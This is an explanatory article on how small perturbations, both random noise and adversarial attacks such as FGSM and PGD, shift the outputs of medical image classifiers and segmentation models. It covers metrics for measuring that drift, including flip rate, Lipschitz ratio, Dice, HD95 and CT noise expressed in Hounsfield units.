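# How small input changes move the predictions of medical image models, and what this shows about their reliability

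## Medical image models and the small changes made to their inputs

A medical image model is a computer program, today almost always a deep neural network, that takes an X-ray, scan, tissue slide or photograph and returns a finding. Developers collect images with known diagnoses and train the network by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the diagnoses as closely as possible. Since 2013 researchers have known that the output of such a network can change completely after a change to the image too small for a human reader to notice.

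The change to the image is called a perturbation, written δ. The model receives x + δ instead of the original image x, and the resulting change in its output is called prediction drift. (Hospitals also use "drift" in a different sense, for a change in a model's performance over months or years.) How much we can learn about a model's reliability from prediction drift depends heavily on the perturbation's source and size.

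### Classifiers and segmentation models

A classifier assigns a whole image to a category. For example, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, used a public collection of chest X-rays to build a classifier for pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Such a model computes a score between 0 and 1 for each X-ray, and the software counts the image as positive if its score is above a decision threshold.

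The threshold is a human choice, and it strongly affects the model's decisions. *Deep Learning for fully automatic detection, segmentation, and Gleason Grade estimation* (2021), a paper on prostate MRI, states that almost every lesion counts as clinically significant cancer at a threshold of 0.01, and almost none does at 0.99. The threshold also determines which changes in the score reverse a decision. At a threshold of 0.50, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the decision, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.70 does not, even though it is about six times as large.

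Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and the model flags 90 of those along with 45 of the 900 others. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 95%. Lowering the threshold for flagging an X-ray would catch more diseased cases but also raise more false alarms. There is no standard threshold, so two published sensitivities may rest on different ones. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), for example, uses the threshold that maximises the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, and selects it separately for each dataset, task and algorithm.

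The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. To compute it, one moves the threshold through all its possible values, plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity, and measures the area under the resulting curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because only the order of the scores matters, a perturbation that lowered every score by 0.1 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though it could move many patients below a fixed decision threshold.

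A segmentation model labels every pixel in an image, or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) in a volume scan. *A comparative study of 2D image segmentation algorithms for traumatic brain lesions* (2020) covers a typical use, in which the model marks each pixel in a CT scan of an injured head as lesion or background, and a clinician can read the size and position of the injury from the map. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) treats segmentation as the classification of pixels, just as other models classify whole images. Because both kinds of model perform classification, the same attacks work on both with little modification.

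The usual score for a segmentation is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn against using it for very small structures. If a model misses 5 pixels of a lesion and makes no other mistake, the Dice coefficient is 0.997 for a 1,000-pixel lesion but 0.67 for a 10-pixel one. A perturbation that changes a few output pixels can therefore look negligible or alarming, depending on the size of the lesion.

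### The size of a perturbation

Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation in one of two ways. The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change made to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. Changing more pixels by the same amount increases the L2 norm but not the L∞ norm.

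The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size that an experiment allows. The L∞ norm limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so each pixel value may rise or fall by at most ε, and all of them may change at once. The images within this limit form a set called a ball around x, although with the L∞ norm it is shaped like a box.

An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. The table gives the figures for a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size.

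| Budget ε | On the 0-to-1 scale | A pixel at grey level 120 may become | L2 norm if every pixel moves by the full ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.004 | 119 to 121 | 0.88 |
| 4/255 | 0.016 | 116 to 124 | 3.5 |
| 32/255 | 0.125 | 88 to 152 | 28 |

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of 2/255 as nearly imperceptible and one of 32/255 as clearly visible. One grey level, or 1/255 of the range, is about the smallest change that an 8-bit file can hold. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that a sensible classifier should not react to differences below the precision of its input.

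Changes with similar values in the L2 column can differ in how visible they are. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L2 norm of 1, slightly more than changing all 50,176 pixels by one level. A reader might notice the white dot but would not notice the one-level change.

A value of ε means little without its pixel scale, which differs between papers. Curl and colleagues convert their images to a range from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 2/255, so a budget of 2/255 on that scale allows a change of only one level. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, rescaled their CT, mammography and MRI pixels to unit variance, so their budget of 0.004 is probably not one grey level, as it would be on a 0-to-1 scale. If an image's pixels had a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, 0.004 after rescaling would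 be about a quarter of a grey level, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase the change.

### Noise, corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Random noise comes from a probability distribution that does not depend on the model. The usual choice is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent value from a bell curve to each pixel. For MRI, some researchers prefer Rician noise, which is closer to the noise a scanner produces.

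A corruption is a simulated version of an ordinary defect. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied six of them to images of bowel tissue: defocus, motion blur, stain variation, altered saturation, pixelation and altered brightness. The budgets above are a poor measure of corruptions, because the L∞ norm measures numerical distance, which is only loosely related to what a person sees and has no fixed relation to what matters clinically. For example, brightening an image by a tenth of the full range moves every pixel by about 25 grey levels, six times the budget of 4/255, though a radiologist would probably read the image the same way.

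Unlike random noise, an adversarial perturbation is computed for a particular image, usually using the model itself, to make the output as wrong as possible within a size limit. It can affect predictions far more than noise of the same size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. These figures come from small networks classifying digits, so they do not carry over to radiology, but they show why testing a model with noise cannot replace testing it with an attack, or vice versa.

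A successful attack proves that an input within the budget can cause a wrong prediction, but it does not show how often a scanner would produce such an input. Szegedy and colleagues describe these inputs as low-probability pockets that random sampling near an image will rarely hit. Zhang and colleagues prefer to ask how likely a wrong prediction is when perturbations come from a stated distribution. That is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but the quality of the answer depends on how well the distribution is chosen.

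### How an attack computes its perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in a 2013 paper. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel within its valid range. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar gradient-based method the same year, and people had been fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters since at least 2004. Researchers were startled that networks with excellent test scores failed in the same way on changes too small to see.

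That first search was slow. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, θ is the set of model weights, and L is the loss, which grows as the output gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while FGSM keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change in loss, not its steepness. FGSM then raises each pixel by ε if brightening it would increase the loss, and lowers it by ε if brightening it would decrease the loss. Finally, clipping brings any pixel outside the allowed range back into it.

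If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the FGSM perturbation would be the most damaging one within the L∞ budget, because each pixel would contribute separately and move as far as allowed in the harmful direction. For a deep network, it only approximates the most damaging perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed for speed and does not try to find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. If FGSM succeeds at ε = 4/255, a perturbation of 1/255 might therefore also succeed.

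Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test, in this form:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attack computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel by a small step α, and computes the gradient again at the new image. The projection Π returns any pixel that has moved beyond the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, a pixel that starts at grey level 120, with a budget of four levels and steps of one, moves to 121, 122, 123 and 124 if the gradient stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 125, so the projection returns it to 124. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel starts moving in the opposite direction, which cannot happen with FGSM because it computes the gradient only once.

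Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random points inside the ball and found that the runs ended at similar values of the loss. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that it was not a proof, because an isolated perturbation with a higher loss could exist that PGD never reaches. FGSM and PGD are both still in routine use, and most of the other attacks that Curl and colleagues ran in 2026 refine the same gradient step.

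These formulas use the correct label, so the attack is untargeted and succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the two attacks are equivalent because there is only one wrong label.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that an attacker targeting a segmentation model changes the loss to cover the labels of many pixels at once. The attacker can also supply a complete false map, such as one that marks the whole image as background, and adjust the scan until the model's output approaches it.

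### Adversarial training

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization attacks the current model, usually with PGD. The outer minimization updates the weights as in ordinary training, but on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The two steps alternate from batch to batch, so the perturbations are always computed against the latest weights. Joel and colleagues attacked half the images in each batch and left the other half unchanged.

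In principle, if the loss in the formula is small for every perturbation within the budget, no attack within the budget can succeed. In practice, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so it does not guarantee this. Even a true guarantee would cover only changes of up to four grey levels per pixel, and would not extend to a brighter exposure or a patient who moved.

The method makes training slow, because every training step includes an attack that itself takes several steps. According to NIST, it also usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images (clean accuracy) as it raises accuracy on attacked images (adversarial accuracy). That tradeoff is awkward for a hospital, since nearly all the images it processes will be unchanged.

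### What the attacker can get at

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and therefore the model's weights. Attacks that require this kind of access to the model are called white-box attacks. Few outsiders would have such access to a commercial product, but NIST still studies white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case.

A black-box attack doesn't require access to the model's internals. If the software shows its scores, an attacker can change the image slightly, record how the scores change, and estimate the gradient from many trials. If it shows only the final decision, the attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original, staying just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The practical limit is the number of queries, which NIST puts at typically under 1,000 for recent methods.

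A transferred attack needs no queries to the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting image to the target. This works often enough to be a standard test, because different networks tend to fail on the same perturbed images. How often it works depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, which the names for these attacks don't always reflect. Finlayson and colleagues called their transferred attacks black-box, but they made them on a separately trained model with the same architecture as the target. Under NIST's current definitions, an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights is "gray-box".

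That 2018 paper was among the first to bring these methods into medicine. It ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about five grey levels, against the pneumothorax classifier and two others, for diabetic eye disease and melanoma. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) applied attacks to skin-lesion classifiers and to models that outline brain structures on MRI.

The two papers study adversarial images for different reasons. Finlayson and colleagues were concerned about fraud. They expected insurers to require an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before paying for treatment, which would give a dishonest clinic a reason to alter the image. The other paper uses adversarial images as a stress test for comparing models, and acknowledges that such images may never occur in naturally acquired data.

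## Measuring how far a prediction moves as the input changes

The simplest way to measure prediction drift is to run the model on a set of images, run it again on perturbed copies, and average the distances that the scores have moved. If f(x) is the score for image x and there are n images, the mean absolute score change is

mean drift = (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ + δᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|

The vertical bars drop the sign of each change, so rises and falls do not cancel. This average ignores how close each score was to the decision threshold. The flip rate depends on exactly that, because it is the share of cases whose decision changes:

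flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[C(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ C(xᵢ)]

C(x) is the model's decision, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An invented example with five patients and a threshold of 0.20 shows how much the two measures can differ.

| Patient | Score before | Score after | Change | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 | negative | negative |
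| B | 0.10 | 0.11 | +0.01 | negative | negative |
| C | 0.19 | 0.21 | +0.02 | negative | **positive** |
| D | 0.22 | 0.19 | −0.03 | positive | **negative** |
| E | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | positive | positive |

The mean drift is only 0.07 / 5 = 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two of the five decisions flip, a rate of 40%. There are two positives both before and after the change, so a hospital that monitored only its daily count of positive results would not notice the flips. With a threshold of 0.50, the same scores would produce no flips. A published flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and some idea of how many scores lie near it.

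A flip also differs from an error, since in a yes-or-no task a flip corrects the prediction if the model was wrong about the original image. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) calls the flip rate the "fooling rate", and its chest X-ray results show how this measure can mislead. An adversarial perturbation, computed separately for each network, flipped 82% of the decisions of Inception V3 but only about 50% of those of VGG16 and VGG19. The VGG networks were hardly more reliable under attack. Half the test images showed pneumonia, and each VGG network assigned most of the perturbed images to a single class, which produces a flip rate of about 50% and leaves almost no diagnostic information in the output.

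The flip rate also depends on which image each prediction is compared with. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a flip probability for sequences of altered images. For random noise, it compares each noisy image with the clean one. For gradual changes, it compares each frame with the previous one, as *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains. Suppose an image brightens over 31 frames, starting from the clean image, and the decision changes only once, at frame 11. The flip rate is 1 in 30 (3%) if each frame is compared with the previous one, but 21 in 30 (70%) if each is compared with the clean image. The comparison with the clean image is the relevant one for a patient who gets one X-ray at one exposure.

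### Worst-case change and the smallest perturbation that flips a decision

The two averages above work with any perturbation, random or adversarial. To describe the most that could happen to one image within a budget, researchers use the worst-case change:

W(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |f(x + δ) − f(x)|

It is also possible to fix the outcome instead of the budget, and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision:

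r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)

If r(x) is two grey levels, no change of one level per pixel can flip that patient's result. For large networks, nobody can usually compute either quantity exactly. An attack finds a damaging perturbation, but it may not find the most damaging or the smallest one. It can therefore underestimate the worst-case change or overestimate the minimum perturbation, and both errors make the model look more stable than it is. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reduces the error by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The result is still only an upper bound on the true minimum.

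The local Lipschitz ratio divides the output change by the input change:

L(x, ε) = max over 0 < ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| / ‖δ‖

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes Lipschitz continuity as a measure of the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small input changes. A local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change in the neighbourhood of one image. A global constant is the largest such ratio over all pairs of inputs, including pixel arrays that look nothing like a medical image, so it can be far larger than the local constant around any real scan.

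A proven upper bound on the local Lipschitz ratio guarantees a minimum size for any perturbation that changes the decision. Suppose a patient has a score of 0.30, the threshold is 0.20, and the ratio is proven to be at most 5 in the L∞ norm over a large enough neighbourhood. The score has to fall by 0.10 to reach the threshold, so the perturbation must be at least 0.10 / 5 = 0.02, or about five grey levels. The largest ratio found by an attack doesn't give this guarantee, because the attack may have missed a steeper direction.

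The ratio also depends on the norm. If adding one grey level to every pixel of a 224 by 224 image moves the score by 0.1, the ratio is about 25 in the L∞ norm and 0.11 in the L2 norm.

### Probabilistic robustness

A worst-case measure gives the same result whether one perturbation in a billion causes an error or half of them do. Probabilistic robustness measures the difference. For an image x with correct label y, it is

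PR(x, ε) = P[C(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn from a stated distribution and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of training methods on general image collections, interprets probabilistic robustness (PR) as the proportion of perturbations that would leave the label correct if one drew them independently and indefinitely. One estimates PR from a finite number of draws. If the model is right on 9,990 of 10,000 perturbed copies, the estimate is 0.999. If it is right on all of 1,000, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, so a claim of very high robustness needs many draws.

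Researchers define PR in two ways. The formula in *PRBench* counts correct predictions, but the accompanying text describes PR as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. Zhang and colleagues repeat both definitions in their study of bowel-tissue images, where they measured PR values well below clean accuracy. The two definitions agree when the model classifies the clean image correctly. If the model misses a tumour in the clean image and in every altered version, PR is 0 by the formula and 1 by the description. The formula suits medicine better because a stable wrong diagnosis is of no use to a patient.

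Zhang and colleagues compute PR separately for each corruption. This is more informative than a single overall figure, because a clinic with blurred images has little use for one that also reflects colour changes.

### Limits of agreement for repeated images

Two real images of the same patient, taken minutes apart, differ in ways that nobody controls: the patient breathes, the camera moves, the detector adds new noise. There is no known δ, so it is impossible to compute a Lipschitz ratio, but it is still possible to compare the scores. The standard tool is the Bland-Altman plot. For each patient, one calculates the difference d between the two scores and plots it against their mean. The 95% limits of agreement are

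mean of d ± 1.96 × standard deviation of d

If the differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05, the limits are about −0.10 and +0.10. About 95% of repeat scores will be within 0.10 of the first, provided the differences roughly follow a bell curve. A patient who scored 0.15 on the first image could therefore score above a threshold of 0.20 on the second.

One pair of limits describes all patients well only if the differences are about equally large everywhere on the scale, which is often not the case for classifiers. Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, found that the differences were largest near the boundaries between classes, which gave their plots an arch shape. They suggest that this is partly because training favours confident predictions, so in uncertain cases the output tends to jump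 from one class to the other instead of taking a middling score. The overall limits are then too wide for clear-cut patients and too narrow for borderline ones, whose predictions are most likely to change when the input does.

Limits of agreement, like the mean drift, do not show whether scores have crossed a threshold between classes. Lemay and colleagues tested a technique that runs a network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the scores. On one model for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, the limits stayed at 0.33 while the share of patients whose images fell into different classes rose from 16% to 47%.

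### Drawing and reading a drift curve

Every measure that uses a budget depends on the budget's size, ε. A drift curve plots one of these measures against ε, for example the flip rate at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. To produce it, the evaluator attacks the same images at each budget until further steps no longer strengthen the attack. The evaluator then adds random perturbations of equal size to those images and plots a second curve on the same axes.

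If the attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation, a single run per image produces the whole accuracy curve. Suppose the smallest perturbations that make the model wrong for five patients are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9 grey levels. Accuracy is then 100% with no perturbation, 80% at a budget of one level, 40% at two, 20% at five, and zero at nine. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that this takes much less computation than PGD, the step-by-step attack described earlier, which needs a separate run for each budget.

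The guide also lists several signs of a faulty attack, most of which are visible on the curve. The attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at two grey levels is also allowed at four. The curve should extend to a budget large enough for the attack to succeed on every image. At ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, so if a model still does better than guessing there, the attack isn't working. Doubling the number of steps should not change the results. These rules don't apply to the random-noise curve, which can dip slightly by chance.

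The slope near zero shows how sensitive the model is to the faintest changes, and the curve turns sharply upward roughly where many patients start crossing the threshold. Two models' curves can also cross. Scionis and colleagues examined published defences for classifiers of everyday photographs and found that changing ε reordered nearly all of them. With the L2 norm, 17 defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, moved by at least five places in the ranking. A claim that one model is more robust than another is therefore incomplete unless it covers the whole range of budgets that matter for the application.

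In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that other developers build classifiers on. Accuracy fell steadily as ε increased in all seven. The perturbation also became more visible on the tissue images, so the results at large ε are weaker evidence about hidden changes than those at small ε. Increasing the attack's step size always did more damage to the network used to compute the perturbation, but the damage to the other six was greatest at an intermediate step size. The measured loss of accuracy therefore depends on the attack's settings as well as on ε, and a careful study reports both.

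### Why the curve needs a random-noise control

An adversarial curve alone cannot show whether the model is fragile to almost any change of a given size or only to changes in particular directions. Random perturbations of the same size are chosen without using information about the model, so any gap between their curve and the adversarial curve is due to direction.

As a control, Hirano and colleagues compared universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, with random patterns of the same L2 norm. They gave the size as a percentage of the images' average norm. The table gives the flip rates for Inception V3. OCT is optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sections of the retina.

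| Images | Size of perturbation | Flip rate, adversarial | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 4% | 92.2% | 14.1% |
| Retinal OCT | 6% | 70.2% | 1.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 4% | 81.7% | 2.4% |

For the retinal and chest images, almost all of the effect comes from the direction of the input change, but random noise alone flipped one in seven of the skin-lesion model's decisions. The adversarial figure alone would not have shown this weakness, which would be a concern even in a hospital with no attackers.

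The percentages in the table are relative to the image norm, so they can't be compared directly between the OCT scans and the chest X-rays. The OCT scans are mostly dark and have a small norm, so a 6% perturbation amounts to only about three grey levels per pixel, compared with about five for a 4% perturbation of a chest X-ray.

Noise and an attack can also differ in size under the same L∞ limit. Attacks such as FGSM move nearly every pixel by the full ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε respects the same limit, but its typical L2 norm is only 58% as large, which makes the noise look more harmless than it should. Moving each pixel up or down by exactly ε, with equal probability, matches the attack in both norms. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image and checking that they succeed less often than the white-box attack,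 because the attack is faulty if they don't.

### Drift in segmentation

A segmentation model outputs an outline. Write M(x) for the model's outline on image x, and R for the expert's reference outline. The Dice coefficient between M(x + δ) and R measures accuracy under perturbation. The Dice coefficient between M(x + δ) and M(x) measures how far the model's outline has moved from the one it drew on the unchanged image, and it requires no expert. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) makes the second comparison for a brain-tumour model and states that it measures stability, not accuracy.

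A model's prediction can move without any change in its accuracy. Suppose the true lesion is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the model outlines a square of the same size that is one pixel too far left on the clean image and one pixel too far right on the perturbed image. Dice against the reference is 0.90 both times, but Dice between the two outlines is 0.80 because the outline has moved by two pixels. A study that reported only the fall in accuracy would record no effect. A model can also have perfect stability and zero accuracy, if it misses the lesion and outlines the same patch of healthy tissue every time.

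Lesion size affects all of these numbers. If a square outline *a* pixels wide shifts sideways by one pixel, the old and new squares share *a*(*a* − 1) pixels, and the Dice coefficient is 1 − 1/*a*. That is 0.90 for a width of 10 and 0.98 for a width of 50, although both outlines moved the same distance. Predicted outlines of small lesions will therefore appear to drift more than those of large ones. Maier-Hein and colleagues' *Metrics Reloaded* recommends reporting results separately by size, and adding a boundary-based measure when structures are small and the reference outlines are uncertain.

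The usual boundary measure is the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, or HD95. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) defines it by measuring the distance from each point on the predicted contour to the nearest point on the reference contour, doing the same in the other direction, and taking the 95th percentile. For the shifted square, HD95 is one pixel at either size. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) also found that a structure's size affects boundary distances considerably less than it affects Dice.

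*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows how much the choice of metric matters with real images. Its tests altered the brightness of 80 images in five steps. By the last step, mean Dice had fallen 4%, from 0.959 to 0.922, while HD95 had risen 86%, from 3.08 to 5.73. The change in Dice is probably more relevant for measuring the overall size of an organ, but the position of the edge, which HD95 assesses, matters more for planning radiotherapy close to the spinal cord.

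Clinicians often use only the volume of a lesion, so it makes sense to measure the change in volume too:

relative volume change = (V(x + δ) − V(x)) / V(x)

None of the three measures can replace the others. The shifted square has a volume change of zero because volume does not depend on position. If the outline grows by one voxel on every side, a cube with sides of 10 voxels gains 73% in volume and one with sides of 50 gains 12%. HD95 differs far less between the two, at about 1.4 voxels for the small cube and 1 for the large one.

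The reference outline is imperfect, which *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists among the known problems with Dice. If two radiologists' outlines of the same tumours typically agree with a Dice of 0.90, a drop from 0.88 to 0.87 after a perturbation means little. One remedy Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest is the normalized surface distance, the share of the boundary within a set tolerance of the reference. The tolerance can match the usual disagreement between experts.

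*Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026), a study of spleen outlines on CT, counts a slice as a failure if its Dice is below 0.5. It applies a Wilcoxon test to the changes in Dice after a perturbation, and uses McNemar's test to compare the number of slices that newly fail with the number that newly succeed. McNemar's test is a sound way to find out whether a perturbation makes results worse overall, but it cannot detect instability that runs equally in both directions. If 200 slices newly failed and 200 newly succeeded, the test would show no overall effect, as it would for patients C and D in the earlier example. Studies therefore also need to report the flip rate. The study computes its confidence intervals by resampling slices, but since neighbouring slices of one patient look alike, resampling whole patients would probably give wider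 intervals.

### Expressing the input change in physical units

A budget of 0.004 means nothing to a radiologist. For CT there is a simple conversion, because CT pixels have a physical scale. Hounsfield units (HU) express how strongly a material absorbs X-rays, with water at 0 and air at −1,000. Before a slice enters a network, software usually keeps only a range of these values, called a window, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. So

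change in HU = ε × width of the window

An ε of 0.004 is a change of 6 HU per pixel with a window 1,500 HU wide, but only 1.6 HU with a window 400 HU wide. Grey levels in an 8-bit file are about 0.004 apart, so 6 HU is also about the smallest change that saving the wide window in that format would preserve.

A change of 6 HU is small compared with the noise already in a CT scan, measured as the standard deviation of pixel values in a region that should be uniform. In *A comparative evaluation of CT global noise calculation methods*, Weaver, Ge and colleagues (2025) analysed 719 patients' scans from one manufacturer's machines. Depending on the method of calculation, noise in soft tissue averaged 14.7 to 21.9 HU for chest scans without contrast and 15.2 to 19.9 HU for similar scans of the abdomen and pelvis. A US government quality measure sets noise limits of 49 HU for routine chest scans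 and 29 HU for routine abdominal scans. If a scan has 15 HU of noise, a separate 6 HU perturbation raises the total to only about 16 HU, because independent variations combine by adding their squares.

Other scans are less noisy. *Evaluation of Radiation Dose and Image Quality in Clinical Routine Protocols* cites noise measurements of 3.5 to 5.7 HU across scanners and protocols, so a 6 HU change is slightly larger than the noise in those scans. Wienholt, Hermans and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Dose CT Quality Assurance at Scale*, found much higher noise, averaging 34 HU in 38,834 low-dose scans from a lung-screening trial. They adjusted that figure to a standard voxel of one cubic millimetre because larger voxels collect more X-rays and are less noisy, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

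Radiation dose has a similar effect. In theory, noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so halving the dose raises it by about 41%. The reconstruction kernel, a filter the scanner's software applies when it builds the image, can matter even more. In Weaver and colleagues' scans for blood clots in the lung, which included smooth and sharp kernels, noise ranged from under 10 HU to over 90. The best comparison for a perturbation is therefore the noise in the scans the model will process.

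Physical units also make it easier to judge how demanding a test was. *Precise Liver Tumor Segmentation in CT Using a Hybrid Deep Learning-Radiomics Framework* (2025) reports that Gaussian noise of up to 10 HU, along with changes of up to 10% in overall intensity, lowered the model's Dice by less than one percentage point. If those scans already had 15 to 20 HU of noise, as Weaver and colleagues' abdominal scans did, an extra 10 HU would bring the total to about 18 to 22 HU, the same effect as reducing the dose by 20% to 30%. That is a modest change in scanning conditions, and the result may not hold for a low-dose protocol.

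A perturbation smaller than the noise could hide in an ordinary scan, but it will not necessarily arise by chance. Noise routinely changes pixels by more than 6 HU, though it does so independently of the model's gradient. The random-noise curve shows whether noise of that size harms the model's predictions.

The size of a perturbation is harder to state for MRI, because its pixel values have no standard unit and change with the scanner and its settings. A multiple of the noise in the same image is a reasonable substitute. For movements and rotations, millimetres and degrees are better than any pixel norm.

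### What image-similarity measures miss

Many papers describe the size of a perturbation with a similarity score between the original and the altered image. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) comes from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared pixel changes. For pixels between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE) decibels

A higher value means a smaller change. Changing every pixel by one grey level gives 48 decibels, and changing every pixel by four gives 36.

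PSNR is the L2 norm on another scale, so it doesn't measure the direction or location of a change. Hirano and colleagues' adversarial and random perturbations had the same L2 norm and therefore essentially the same PSNR, but the adversarial ones flipped 82% of chest X-ray decisions and the random ones 2%. A faint nodule might cover 5 by 5 pixels of a 224 by 224 image and be 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. The nodule may be cancer, but erasing it gives a PSNR of 47 decibels, almost the same as changing every pixel by one grey level.

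The structural similarity index (SSIM) is closer to human vision. It compares two images, x and x′, through a small sliding window, and in each position calculates

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

where μ and μ′ are the average brightness in the window for the two images, σ² and σ′² are the variances, s is the covariance between them, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. The result is 1 for identical images, and the overall score is the average over all positions. SSIM penalises a uniform change in brightness less than PSNR does, as long as the pattern stays the same. Because of the averaging, however, a small lesion still has little influence on the total.

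*MedFM-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for medical foundation models, uses SSIM, an image similarity score, to set five levels of severity, so that blur at level 3 and noise at level 3 alter the image by a similar amount. This is fairer than choosing the strength of each corruption by hand, but it does not make the corruptions clinically equal, since a blur that hides a hairline fracture may leave a large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) obvious. In attack experiments, similarity scores are also only weakly related to whether the attack succeeds.

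### What drift alone cannot tell

A program that returned a score of 0.10 for every image would be useless, but its mean drift, flip rate, Lipschitz ratio and limits of agreement would all be zero. Probabilistic robustness is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts correct answers. Still, if 95% of the patients are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy has an average probabilistic robustness of 95%.

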